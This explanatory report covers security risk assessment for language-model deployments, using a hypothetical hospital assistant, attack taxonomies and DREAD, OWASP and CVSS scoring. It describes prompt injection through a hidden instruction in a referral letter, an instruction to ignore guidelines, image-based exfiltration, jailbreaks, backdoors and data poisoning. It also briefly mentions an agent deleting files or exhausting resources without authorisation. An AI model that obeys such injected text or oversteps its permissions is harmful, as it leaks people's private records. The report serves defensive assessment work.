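# Assessing the security risks of large language models, with evaluations in health, finance and education

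## Language model deployments and the steps of a risk assessment

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing. It produces answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar use, but organisations also connect these models to their own records and software so that staff, customers or students can make requests in ordinary sentences. A security risk assessment of such a system is an organised attempt to find out how someone could attack it, how likely a successful attack is, how much harm would follow, and which precautions are worth taking.

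The assessment covers more than the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a large language model system as one or more models plus their prompts, safety policies, retrieval components, memory, tools, monitoring and human operators. The shorter term "deployment" means roughly the same thing, a language model together with the application, data, tools, users and permissions around it. They define the system this broadly because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in a system with permission to write to a database, a difference that a test of the model alone would miss.

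### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital sets up an assistant for its clinic staff in an ordinary way. It rents access to a model from a vendor, and its developers build an application around the model. They write a system prompt, which is text that the application sends to the model with every request and contains rules such as "discuss only patients under this user's care". They set up a document store with clinic guidelines and referral letters, many of which arrive as PDF files from outside practices. They also add tools, which are functions that the application can run when the model's output calls for them. These tools look up records, book appointments and send messages. User accounts determine which records each person may open.

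A nurse logs in and types a request to summarise a patient's new referral letter and book the follow-up it recommends. The application checks her account and fetches the letter from the store. It then combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the letter, the conversation so far and the nurse's request into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model generates a summary, followed by a structured line with the name of the booking tool, a patient number and a date. The model has no direct access to the calendar, so the application extracts the structured line and makes the booking with the hospital's credentials. It appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which generates the closing reply. The nurse sees the summary and the confirmed date.

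### Instructions and data in one stream

The letter in this example came from outside the hospital. Its sender could have added an instruction, in white type on a white background, to send the patient's full record to a particular address. The nurse would not see this instruction, but the model would receive it in the same sequence of tokens as the hospital's rules and the nurse's request. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates text to summarise from instructions to follow. If the model then generates a call to the messaging tool and the application has no further check, the application sends the record out of the hospital.

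This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect if the attacker hides it in material that the model processes, such as the letter.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command written in the language SQL, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and have the database execute it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. His reason is that a database engine processes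 commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from certain places, or mark which passages are data. These measures lower the rate of successful attacks, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

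He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In the older literature, a confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher privileges for them. On this view, the hospital should ask what the worst outcome would be if the sender of the letter could use the messaging tool directly.

His claim is a hedged forecast about models of the current kind, and it concerns the model more than the deployment. Ordinary code around the model can still block a record from being sent to an unknown address, whatever the model generates. But the claim affects what an assessor can record. Once a developer rewrites a faulty database call as a parameterised query, the assessor can mark that weakness closed. With prompt injection, an attacker can always try another wording, so the assessor can usually only estimate how often attacks will still succeed.

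### What can go wrong, and how much it matters

Security specialists classify harm to information as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang apply all three to language model systems. In the hospital, confidentiality fails when the assistant sends a patient's record to an outsider. Integrity fails when someone slips a false dosage guideline into the document store and the assistant repeats it to staff. Availability fails when an attacker floods the assistant with very long requests until it stops responding or the hospital has spent its budget with the vendor. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also add other objectives, including agency control, which means the model cannot go beyond what its user intended, its tools permit or the organisation's policy allows.

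The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, is a common starting point for defining the terms of risk. A threat, in the narrower sense needed for security, is something that could go wrong through an attacker's act or the system's own unauthorised act. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat succeed. Threats and vulnerabilities rarely match one to one, so NIST recommends analysing whole scenarios rather than pairing single threats with single vulnerabilities. The white-type letter, for example, works because the model fails to separate text from orders, the messaging tool accepts any address, and no member of staff approves outgoing messages.

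Risk combines likelihood with impact, where impact is how much harm follows if the attack succeeds. Likelihood has two parts: somebody has to try the attack, and the attempt has to cause harm. It also needs a stated period, such as the next year:

likelihood of harm = likelihood of an attempt × likelihood that an attempt causes harm

If the hospital's assessors estimate a 40% chance that someone sends such a letter this year, and a 25% chance that it then leads to a disclosure, the likelihood is 10%. These figures are made up, and the calculation assumes at most one attempt in the year. For attacks that are almost certain to happen, NIST suggests also estimating how many times they will happen. A laboratory test that sends the assistant hundreds of hostile letters can help assessors estimate the 25%, but not the 40%, which depends on what attackers want, what they can do and whom they choose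 to target. Assessors often use exploitability, or how easy an attack is to carry out, in place of likelihood, but it is not a probability. Attackers may attempt a difficult but profitable attack more often than an easy one that earns them nothing.

The method for combining likelihood and impact is not fully settled. Many organisations multiply them. This gives the same result, £10,000, for a one-in-ten chance of losing £100,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £10 million, although the larger loss might close a clinic. NIST prescribes no formula and allows an organisation to report risk as several values, one for each type of harm.

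Two further terms mark the moment at which someone makes the estimate. Inherent risk, in the definition that NIST's *Inherent Risk* glossary entry takes from the accounting world's COSO framework, is the risk before management has done anything specific to change it. Residual risk is what remains after defences are in place. The gap between them is the supposed benefit of the defences, and it is only as good as the evidence that they work. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guideline better known by its number, ISO 31000, includes a dry note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.)

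### From scope to review

ISO 31000 covers risks of every kind, and its steps are scope, identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment, and monitoring and review. ISO uses the term "risk assessment" only for identification, analysis and evaluation. NIST divides the work into preparing, conducting, communicating and maintaining an assessment. Despite the different labels, the frameworks describe similar work. In *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes*, Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues (2024) compared frameworks from NIST, ISO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and found the same sequence from identification to monitoring in all of them.

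*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), the most recent NIST guidance on these steps, specifies where to record the results. Assessors keep a risk register, a table with one row per risk, and at each step they fill in the columns that the next step needs.

The hospital first sets the scope of the assessment and the risk criteria that later steps will use. The scope covers the assistant, its document store, its tools and its staff accounts, but might exclude the vendor's data centre. For the criteria, the hospital decides how much risk it will accept. Quinn and colleagues distinguish risk appetite, a broad statement from an organisation's leaders, from risk tolerance, a specific limit that people can check. Their sample health-care provider has a low appetite for exposures caused by weak access control, and its tolerance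 is that every critical health-care application must use multi-factor authentication. Their sample university accepts the loss of up to 10% of students' laptops, but only if it bans sensitive data from those machines. For the assistant, a tolerance might be that no patient data leaves the hospital without a staff member's approval. Setting tolerances before testing helps, because an organisation that has already seen the results can choose tolerances to fit them.

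Within that boundary, the assessors identify risks by listing what is valuable, who or what might damage it, which weaknesses would allow the damage, and what the damage would be. They consider attackers such as a user who can only type prompts, an outsider who controls a document that the system may later retrieve, and an insider with access to logs or settings. They then write each risk as a scenario short enough for the register's description column, such as "An outsider hides instructions in a referral letter; the assistant sends a patient's record to an outside address."

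Risk analysis assigns each scenario a likelihood, an impact and an exposure. According to Quinn and colleagues, the organisation chooses how to determine exposure, for example by multiplying likelihood by impact. The entries may be numbers or words such as "high", depending on the scoring scale. ISO uses "likelihood" for any chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, so an entry may rest on a thousand trials or on a conversation, and two risk registers with identical entries can deserve very different levels of trust. NIST cautions that risk assessments often do not measure risk precisely, and that their results depend on the method, the data and the skill of the people involved. It asks assessors to record their reasons along with the values so that others can repeat the work.

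The next step is to evaluate the estimates. *ISO 31000:2018*, a college textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, describes evaluation as applying the risk criteria to decide how significant each risk is and which to address first. The hospital may accept a risk that is within its tolerance. A 10% yearly chance of disclosure is incompatible with a tolerance of no unapproved messages, so the hospital assigns that scenario a priority and passes it to the people who must treat it.

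The hospital can treat a risk in several ways. It can reduce the risk, perhaps by withdrawing the messaging tool whenever the prompt contains a letter from outside. It can share the risk through insurance, which covers some of the financial loss but doesn't help a patient whose record has leaked. Managers can reconsider how much risk they will tolerate. Or the hospital can avoid the risk by redesigning the assistant or dropping the feature. Quinn and colleagues expect avoidance to be rare, but it may come up more often for language models, because David C advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection may not be a good use of one. The treatment step produces the chosen controls, an estimate of the residual risk, and indicators with thresholds that will show whether the controls are working.

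During review, the organisation tracks those indicators and uses the results in the next round, where the residual risk from the last cycle becomes the current risk. NIST regards any assessment as valid only for a limited time, because organisations and threats change. An assessment of a language model deployment can also become outdated because the vendor replaces the model or a developer adds a tool. Attackers also respond to defences by changing their target, timing or method, which NIST calls threat shifting, so a control that stopped last year's letters may not stop this year's.

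### Attacks, mistakes and misuse elsewhere

If a hospital's assistant gives a doctor the wrong dose, whether that is a security failure depends on the cause. It is an attack if someone planted a false guideline in the document store, but a reliability problem if the model simply generated a wrong figure. The patient may come to the same harm either way, but tests predict ordinary errors better than they predict attacks. An error rate measured on ordinary questions is a fair guide to next month's errors, provided the questions and the model stay much the same. A success rate measured on attacks is a weaker guide because attackers choose their attempts and learn from failures.

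Published lists often mix attacks with failures that no attacker caused. The ten threats that Pankajakshan and colleagues rate, which they take from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), include prompt injection and model theft but also overreliance, where people trust a false answer that no attacker influenced. Mixing them is defensible in a register of everything that might hurt an organisation, and NIST itself counts human error and equipment failure among the sources of threats. But it misleads anyone who reads the total as a measure of resistance to attack. Pankajakshan and colleagues also describe a less clear-cut case, a file summariser whose plug-in can delete files as well as open them, so that an innocent complaint from a user might lead to a deletion. This belongs with security because the system would be doing something nobody had authorised, even though nobody had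 attacked it.

A separate matter is whether a model helps criminals against somebody else. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write a convincing letter from a bank has not broken into that bank's systems. NIST keeps these apart in its draft guidance for AI, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as different, though overlapping, areas of work. (NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and its project page, now headed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* with "SI" for "super intelligence", still lists it as under review.)

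From here on, this report deals mainly with attacks on the deployment. Some security tests in particular sectors instead measure how much a model helps with wrongdoing elsewhere, usually by counting how often it complies with harmful requests. The two kinds of results are easy to confuse, partly because a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse, can serve either purpose. If a model writes a scam script in 60 of 100 attempts, that matters to the people who might receive the scam, but a bank can learn very little from it about whether to let its own assistant move customers' money.

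## Attacks on language models and how surveys classify them

The hospital needs a list of known attacks to fill the first rows of its risk register, and most assessors start from a published one. Some attacks begin long before deployment, when a developer gathers text to train the model, while others require only access to a chat box. It is convenient to cover them in order, from training to daily use.

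### Poisoned data and tampered models

Developers train a model on websites, books, forums and code, then adjust it with smaller sets of example instructions and human preferences. In data poisoning, an attacker compromises the model's integrity by planting material in one of these collections. The attacker needs some influence over what the developer gathers, for example through a web page or a contributed dataset. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a special case, the backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a word, a topic or a code comment, appears in its input. Such a model can pass the usual tests because they don't contain the trigger. A very large training set dilutes each planted passage, but it is also impossible to check entirely by hand.

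An attacker with access to a finished model's files can tamper with the model without touching its training data. Many organisations download models from public sites, along with adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) and the code that loads them. A malicious adapter can alter the model's answers while the original file stays the same, and a downloaded package can contain code that runs when opened, putting confidentiality, integrity and availability at risk. A hospital that rents its model can't inspect these files and depends on the vendor to do so.

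Attackers can also target the hospital's own document store, which the assistant searches when answering questions, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To show staff a false dosage guideline, an attacker only has to get it into the store and word it so that the search picks it for the right question. This attack also compromises integrity, but this time the hospital can find the document and delete it.

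### Attacks through the prompt

Direct prompt injection requires access to the conversation. In one scenario from OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an attacker tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data and send emails. Indirect injection requires control over content that the application will later read, such as a web page, an email, a support ticket or a PDF. In another OWASP scenario, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden instructions on the page make the model add an image to its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server and can include text from the conversation, which the server receives when the user's program loads the image. This works even if the model has no tool for sending messages. These attacks can compromise confidentiality, integrity or both.

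Attackers also use prompts to reveal the system prompt and other text that users aren't supposed to see. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that this is a serious breach if developers have put passwords or private data in that text, whereas general advice on tone is of little use to an attacker.

A jailbreak requires only that the attacker can send prompts, though being able to send many and adjust them helps. Known methods include role play, translation, encoding, and pressure over several turns. Attackers can also use a program to search for strings of characters that weaken a model's refusals, and these strings sometimes work on other models too. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count a successful jailbreak as a loss of integrity and of safety, which they treat as a security objective in its own right. The attacker gets forbidden text or, if the chatbot has tools, possibly a forbidden action.

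Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM in the Middle* that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. The difference matters to the hospital because a model that resisted every jailbreak could still follow the instruction in the white-type letter. That instruction is to send a record, which the assistant does every day and no developer trained it to refuse.

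### Extraction, leakage and exhaustion

Models memorise some of their training text, especially rare or repeated passages, and an attacker with ordinary access can extract those passages with suitable prompts. Membership inference is a narrower attack, in which someone who already holds a particular record estimates whether it was in the training data. Even this can cause harm. If an addiction clinic trained a model only on its patients' notes, confirming that a person's record was among them would reveal that the person was a patient. To steal a model, an attacker must send it many queries and pay to train a copy on the answers. All of these attacks breach confidentiality, but the victim of model theft is the model's owner rather than the people in the data.

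Leakage between sessions happens when one user's material appears in another user's conversation because of shared memory, a shared document store or a software fault. The recipient may not have attacked anything. Moia and colleagues describe a case in which a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details. According to the trade publication SC Media, an attacker may be able to infer what is in other customers' documents when several customers share one search index, even with login controls in place. These leaks breach confidentiality, and training the model to memorise less wouldn't prevent them because the data didn't come from its training.

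Resource exhaustion is an attack on availability. An attacker can flood the assistant with very long inputs or send requests that set off repeated tool calls. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted in an article by the security vendor ReversingLabs, says one request can become dozens or hundreds of background operations. An agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools) can also exhaust resources without an attacker if it gets stuck in a loop.

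### Misuse of tools and memory

Attacks on tools use one of the routes above to make a model take an action. The attacker must get text to a model that holds useful permissions, perhaps through a document, another program's output, or a tool's description. The model then becomes a confused deputy, using its permissions on the attacker's behalf. If the assistant keeps a memory between conversations, an attacker can leave a false note there that affects sessions weeks later. Where several agents exchange messages, one can pass the attacker's instruction to another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang mark tool misuse as a frequent threat to all of their eight security objectives except fairness.

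How much an attacker gains depends heavily on the functions, permissions and autonomy the hospital chooses to give the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP traces what it calls excessive agency to excesses in all three.

### Five ways to divide the field

The main classifications agree fairly well on which attacks exist, but they differ in purpose and in how their makers chose what to include.

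Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify attacks by the stage at which they arise, using eight stages from data collection to maintenance. They include an ordinary software weakness only if the language model changes the route of the attack or the harm it does, as when the model writes the database query used in an SQL injection. They began with well-known papers, followed the citations, and compared the result with the lists from OWASP, MITRE and NIST. They then coded representative papers by stage, security objective, attacker capability, mechanism and defence. They aimed to organise the field rather than cover it exhaustively, and their protocol has no fixed search query that another team could rerun.

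Moia and colleagues used a more formal method, following PRISMA, a set of guidelines for systematic reviews. They searched four scholarly sources with a published query and found 2,217 references. They removed 214 duplicates and ruled out another 1,567 from their titles and abstracts. After reading the remaining 436, they rejected 106 for lack of substantial discussion and 93 as only loosely relevant, and set aside 81 that were themselves reviews. They added 42 papers cited by the remaining 156, for a total of 198. They describe the full-text stage as a subjective analysis. The review covers ordinary software flaws as well as attacks specific to language models, but leaves out the consequences of misuse. It labels each threat for confidentiality, integrity or availability, assigns it a severity level, and relates threats to uses such as chatbots, retrieval systems and agents.

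NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has a wider scope, covering predictive systems, such as those that recognise road signs, as well as generative ones. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They exclude inaccuracy that no attacker caused, so of the five lists, theirs best suits a reader who wants attacks only. The taxonomy also has a category for misuse violations, which the networking company Cisco explains as the use of a model to produce output that could harm other people. Jailbreaking a model to get a scam script belongs in this category, which is separate from damage to the deployment.

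MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base modelled on its older catalogue of conventional computer attacks. ATLAS describes an attack as a sequence of tactics, which are the attacker's successive aims, such as getting in or taking data out. Techniques are the ways of achieving them. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor's guide, counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies in the November 2025 version. Contributors propose entries, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the hospital group HCA Healthcare among the contributors to the latest round, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. MITRE (2026) has also used ATLAS to map incidents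 involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and to find the techniques that attackers used repeatedly. This mapping is closer to investigation than to a literature review, but the cases are ones that people noticed and submitted, so they aren't a representative sample.

OWASP (the W now stands for "Worldwide") has the shortest list and probably the most familiar. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications is for people who build and secure software. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary, gives the current order:

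1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Vectors and embeddings are the numerical forms in which a retrieval system stores text for searching. According to Invicti, the list covers models as components of an application, while a separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers models that act as agents. Both lists arguably apply to the hospital's assistant, which reads letters and books appointments.

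Agreement among the five classifications is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who compile them read one another's work. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang checked their categories against the three institutional lists, and OWASP (2026) maps its entries to NIST and ATLAS.

### The hospital letter in each scheme

The table applies each scheme's categories to the white-type letter, assuming that the attack works and a patient's record leaves the hospital. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added several names for the steps of such an attack to ATLAS.

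| Scheme | Where the letter belongs |
|---|---|
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Indirect prompt injection by an "external-content adversary"; it crosses the stages of retrieval, prompting and tool execution |
| Moia and colleagues | Confidentiality, if the assessor starts from the leak; integrity, if the assessor starts from the altered behaviour |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy compromises |
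| ATLAS, with names from MITRE | A chain: prompt injection, then data from an AI agent's tools, then exfiltration through a tool |
| OWASP 2026, with names from Invicti | Prompt injection as the cause, sensitive information disclosure as the result, excessive agency as the condition that allowed it |

The first disagreement is over how many things happened. ATLAS records at least three steps, NIST's scheme has a single named attack, and OWASP's list has three overlapping risks. An assessor who copies OWASP's headings into a register could enter the letter three times and add up the scores as if each were for a separate danger. Writing whole scenarios, as NIST advises, avoids this.

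The schemes also differ on what an injection can damage. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang mark it against six objectives, but not availability. They mark only frequent primary effects, so the difference may come from a stricter threshold. Even so, a hospital that used only their table might overlook the risk that an injection in a letter could stop its assistant from working.

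Prompt injection and poisoning can overlap. OWASP's 2025 scenarios for prompt injection include one in which an attacker alters a document in a retrieval store. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give poisoning of the store a separate row but accept that one attack can be both. The letter fits both descriptions because it is malicious material in a store and carries an instruction. A false dosage guideline with no instruction in it is only poisoning. The distinction matters because a filter that looks for commands might catch the letter but would find no command to flag in the guideline.

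### How OWASP produces its ranking

Earlier editions of the Top 10 relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, OWASP compared their vote with incidents for the first time. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that its software classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project leaders thought a single noisy year of data should not override practitioners' collective judgement.

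The effect of that weighting is easy to see with made-up scores out of ten. Suppose voters give one risk a 10 and the incident record gives it a 1, while another risk gets a 2 from voters and a 9 from the record:

first risk: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75

second risk: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.75

The first stays far ahead, although the second appears much more often in the incident record. Something similar happened with two actual entries. Prompt injection ranks first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. According to Invicti, misinformation was near the top of the incident record, but voters put it near the bottom, and it finished seventh.

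OWASP explains the low count of injections by saying that teams work hard to stop them, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the incident data can't confirm it. A high count would have supported ranking injection first, and OWASP has treated a low count as compatible with that ranking too. Other explanations fit just as well. A company whose private assistant leaks a record may never notice the hidden text, or may have no reason to report it to a vulnerability database. A classifier sorting a report of leaked data may also file it under disclosure, the result, when the cause was an injection. The hospital letter could easily be left out of the count for these reasons.

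The ranking of excessive agency has stronger support. It rose from sixth to third, and in OWASP's announcement Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity names it as the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. Still, each rank only shows a risk's position relative to the others. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth while its definition broadened. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the entries above it had become more urgent, not because the risk had diminished.

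The ranking is therefore an informed opinion about priorities, partly checked against events, and isn't based mainly on measured frequency. The hospital can use it to decide what to examine first, but can't infer a risk's likelihood from its rank.

### What an assessor still has to find out

None of these sources gives a base rate, which is the number of attacks over a period divided by the number of deployments exposed to them. The 198 papers in the review by Moia and colleagues reflect what researchers chose to study. ATLAS's case studies are examples. OWASP counts 6,639 incidents but not the deployments exposed, and some of those incidents involve no attacker. A thousand incidents would be alarming among two thousand deployments and much less so among ten million. To estimate the chance that someone sends a hostile letter, the hospital has to use its own mail logs, the experience of similar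 clinics, or the judgement of people who know why somebody would want the records.

The answer also depends on the deployment, since the letter is far less dangerous if the assistant can't send messages. Invicti notes that OWASP rates exposed hidden context anywhere from informational to critical, depending on what the exposure leads to. *LLM in the Middle* partly accounts for deployment by linking threats to types of use, but those types can't include the hospital's particular permissions, staff habits and outside correspondents. The hospital should check whether each catalogue entry applies to its own deployment, and may find that some don't.

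Lists also go out of date quickly. Vectra AI puts ATLAS at 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 a month later, and Cunningham and Dotter say that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. Some of that growth comes from better cataloguing rather than new kinds of attack, so the count is a poor measure of danger. OWASP has also changed its headings. The ten threats that Pankajakshan and colleagues took from an earlier edition included model theft and overreliance, and neither is a heading now. Infosecurity Magazine reports that theft by copying a model is now part of unbounded consumption, so a loss of confidentiality falls under a heading mostly about cost and availability.

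OWASP's labels can change meaning between editions. LLM07 was system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition but is misinformation in the 2026 edition, where the old entry has become LLM08 with a broader definition. A risk register that lists only "LLM07" is therefore ambiguous, so assessors need to record the edition beside every label and check the older rows when a new edition appears.

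## Scoring a single attack with DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and CVSS

After entering the white-type letter in its risk register, the hospital needs a score to help it decide whether to deal with the letter before or after the other rows. Security teams had three common scales for this before language models became widespread, and researchers have since tried all three on attacks against models. DREAD is the average of five ratings. OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology combines a likelihood level with an impact level. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts a set of fixed choices into a severity from 0 to 10. The example ratings of the letter are invented, and another assessor could defend different ones.

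### DREAD

Microsoft developed DREAD, which is named after the five factors it rates: damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Each factor gets a number from 1 to 10, where higher always means more danger, and the score is the unweighted average. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) classifies scores below 4 as low, from 4 to just under 7 as medium, and 7 or above as high.

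The hospital might score the letter 8 for damage, because the attack leaks a full patient record, and 6 for reproducibility, because the model won't follow the hidden instruction every time. Exploitability could be 8, since the attacker needs only a PDF. The score for affected users could be 3, because each letter exposes one patient, and discoverability could be 7, because prompt injection is well known.

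(8 + 6 + 8 + 3 + 7) ÷ 5 = 6.4, which is medium

A colleague might give affected users a 7 because the same trick threatens every patient with an outside referral. The overall score then rises to 7.2, which is high. The factor is defined as how many users would be affected, which fits both readings.

Only two of DREAD's five ratings concern harm, and the other three concern how easy the attack is. Suppose a prankster finds a phrase that makes the assistant answer in rhyme. The attack might get 1 for damage, 1 for affected users and 10 for each of the other three, which also averages 6.4. An assessor can distinguish the prank from the letter only by going back to the separate ratings.

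### OWASP Risk Rating

OWASP's method avoids that problem by keeping likelihood and impact apart until the last step. An assessor rates sixteen factors from 0 to 9, in four groups of four, and averages each group. For the letter, the ratings might be:

| Group | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | skill 3, motive 9, opportunity 7, size of group 5 | 6.00 |
| Weakness | ease of discovery 7, ease of exploit 5, awareness 9, intrusion detection 8 | 7.25 |
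| Technical impact | confidentiality 6, integrity 0, availability 0, accountability 7 | 3.25 |
| Business impact | financial damage 3, reputation 5, non-compliance 5, privacy violation 3 | 4.00 |

Motive is the reward that attackers expect. A high rating for intrusion detection means that the hospital probably wouldn't notice the attack, and a high rating for accountability means that it would struggle to trace the sender. The first two groups give the likelihood and the last two give the impact:

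likelihood = (6.00 + 7.25) ÷ 2 = 6.625

impact = (3.25 + 4.00) ÷ 2 = 3.625

An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The assessor then looks up the pair of levels in a matrix:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

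The letter has a high likelihood and a medium impact, so its overall severity is high. The likelihood score of 6.6 is an average of eight judgements about attackers and the weakness, with no time period attached, so the hospital can't read it as a 66% chance or use it as the yearly probability of a disclosure.

### CVSS

CVSS comes from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, and organisations mostly use it for flaws in ordinary software. Its core is the base score, which describes the features of a weakness that stay constant over time. In version 3.1 the assessor makes eight choices, and each choice except scope has a numerical weight:

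| Base metric | Choices and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker can strike from) | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.50 if the scope changes) |
| User interaction (whether someone other than the attacker must act) | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
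| Scope (whether the harm spreads beyond the weak component) | unchanged or changed; this selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability impact, one choice for each | none 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |

The sender of the letter works over a network, faces low complexity and needs no account, but a nurse has to request the summary. Confidentiality impact is high, and the other two impacts are none. If the scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

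exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.595

base score = 2.835 + 3.595 = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5

The bands match DREAD's, with an extra level, critical, from 9 upwards, so 6.5 is medium. But the assessor could also argue that the scope changes, because the weakness is in the assistant while the record belongs to a separate records system. That brings in a different formula, in which 0.56 is again the value of the square bracket:

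impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.993

base score = 1.08 × (2.835 + 3.993) = 7.374, rounded up to 7.4

The letter is now high. Both formulas cap the score at 10. (Mansour Bahar and Wazan print the factor of 1.08 in the unchanged-scope formula as well, but this is a mistake, and some of their own scores come out right only without it.)

Two optional groups of metrics adjust the base score. The temporal group covers factors that change over time, such as whether working attack code exists and whether a fix is available. The environmental group lets an organisation state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to it, and change the base metric values to match its own installation. For example, a hospital that had removed the assistant's messaging tool would account for that in the environmental metrics. Published comparisons of attacks usually use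 only the base score.

Version 4.0 replaces the single scope choice with two sets of impact ratings, one for the vulnerable system and one for any subsequent systems the harm spreads to (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026, *SkillVetBench*). The hospital could record no harm to the assistant and a high loss of confidentiality in the records system, which removes some of the guesswork. Version 4.0 also adds a metric for attack requirements, the conditions that must already hold for the attack to work. It keeps the temporal group's metric for working attack code, but renames it exploit maturity and moves it to a group called threat.

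### What the OWASP method does to two attacks

In 2024, Pankajakshan and colleagues made an early attempt to apply the OWASP Risk Rating method to language models. They argued that lists such as OWASP's Top 10 describe threats but don't help organisations judge how severe those threats are for them. They used a scenario to rate the attackers' skill and motive, linked the weakness to the components it depended on, and then rated the technical and business impact. Their results matrix had separate entries for developers who adapt open models, developers who rent a model from a provider, and end users. They demonstrated the process on a hypothetical case, which suggests that the method can be applied but doesn't show that its ratings predict real attacks.

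Moia and colleagues scored their catalogue of threats with OWASP Risk Rating and CVSS 3.1. They wrote a scenario for each threat and assumed that missing or badly configured protection left the target vulnerable. They left out business impact because it varies by company, and used only the CVSS base metrics. Their likelihood scores therefore apply to deployments that lack the relevant defence, and a hospital that has it should expect a lower likelihood.

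They publish every rating as a string of characters, so anyone can rework the arithmetic. OWASP proposes only a label for overall severity, but Moia and colleagues also multiplied likelihood by impact to see how the numbers fell under the labels. Two of their threats to availability, A01 and A03, come out in opposite orders:

| Threat | Likelihood | Technical impact | Product | OWASP label | CVSS 3.1 |
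|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A01 | 5.75 (medium) | 5.75 (medium) | 33.1 | Medium | 5.9 (medium) |
| A03 | 4.75 (medium) | 6.75 (high) | 32.1 | High | 7.4 (high) |

A01 has the larger product but the lower label because the matrix uses only levels. Averages of 5.75 and 3 are both "medium", so A01 gets no credit for being near the top of that band on both likelihood and impact. A03's impact crosses the threshold of 6 into "high", which is enough to move it up a row. Its lower likelihood makes no difference because 4.75 is also "medium".

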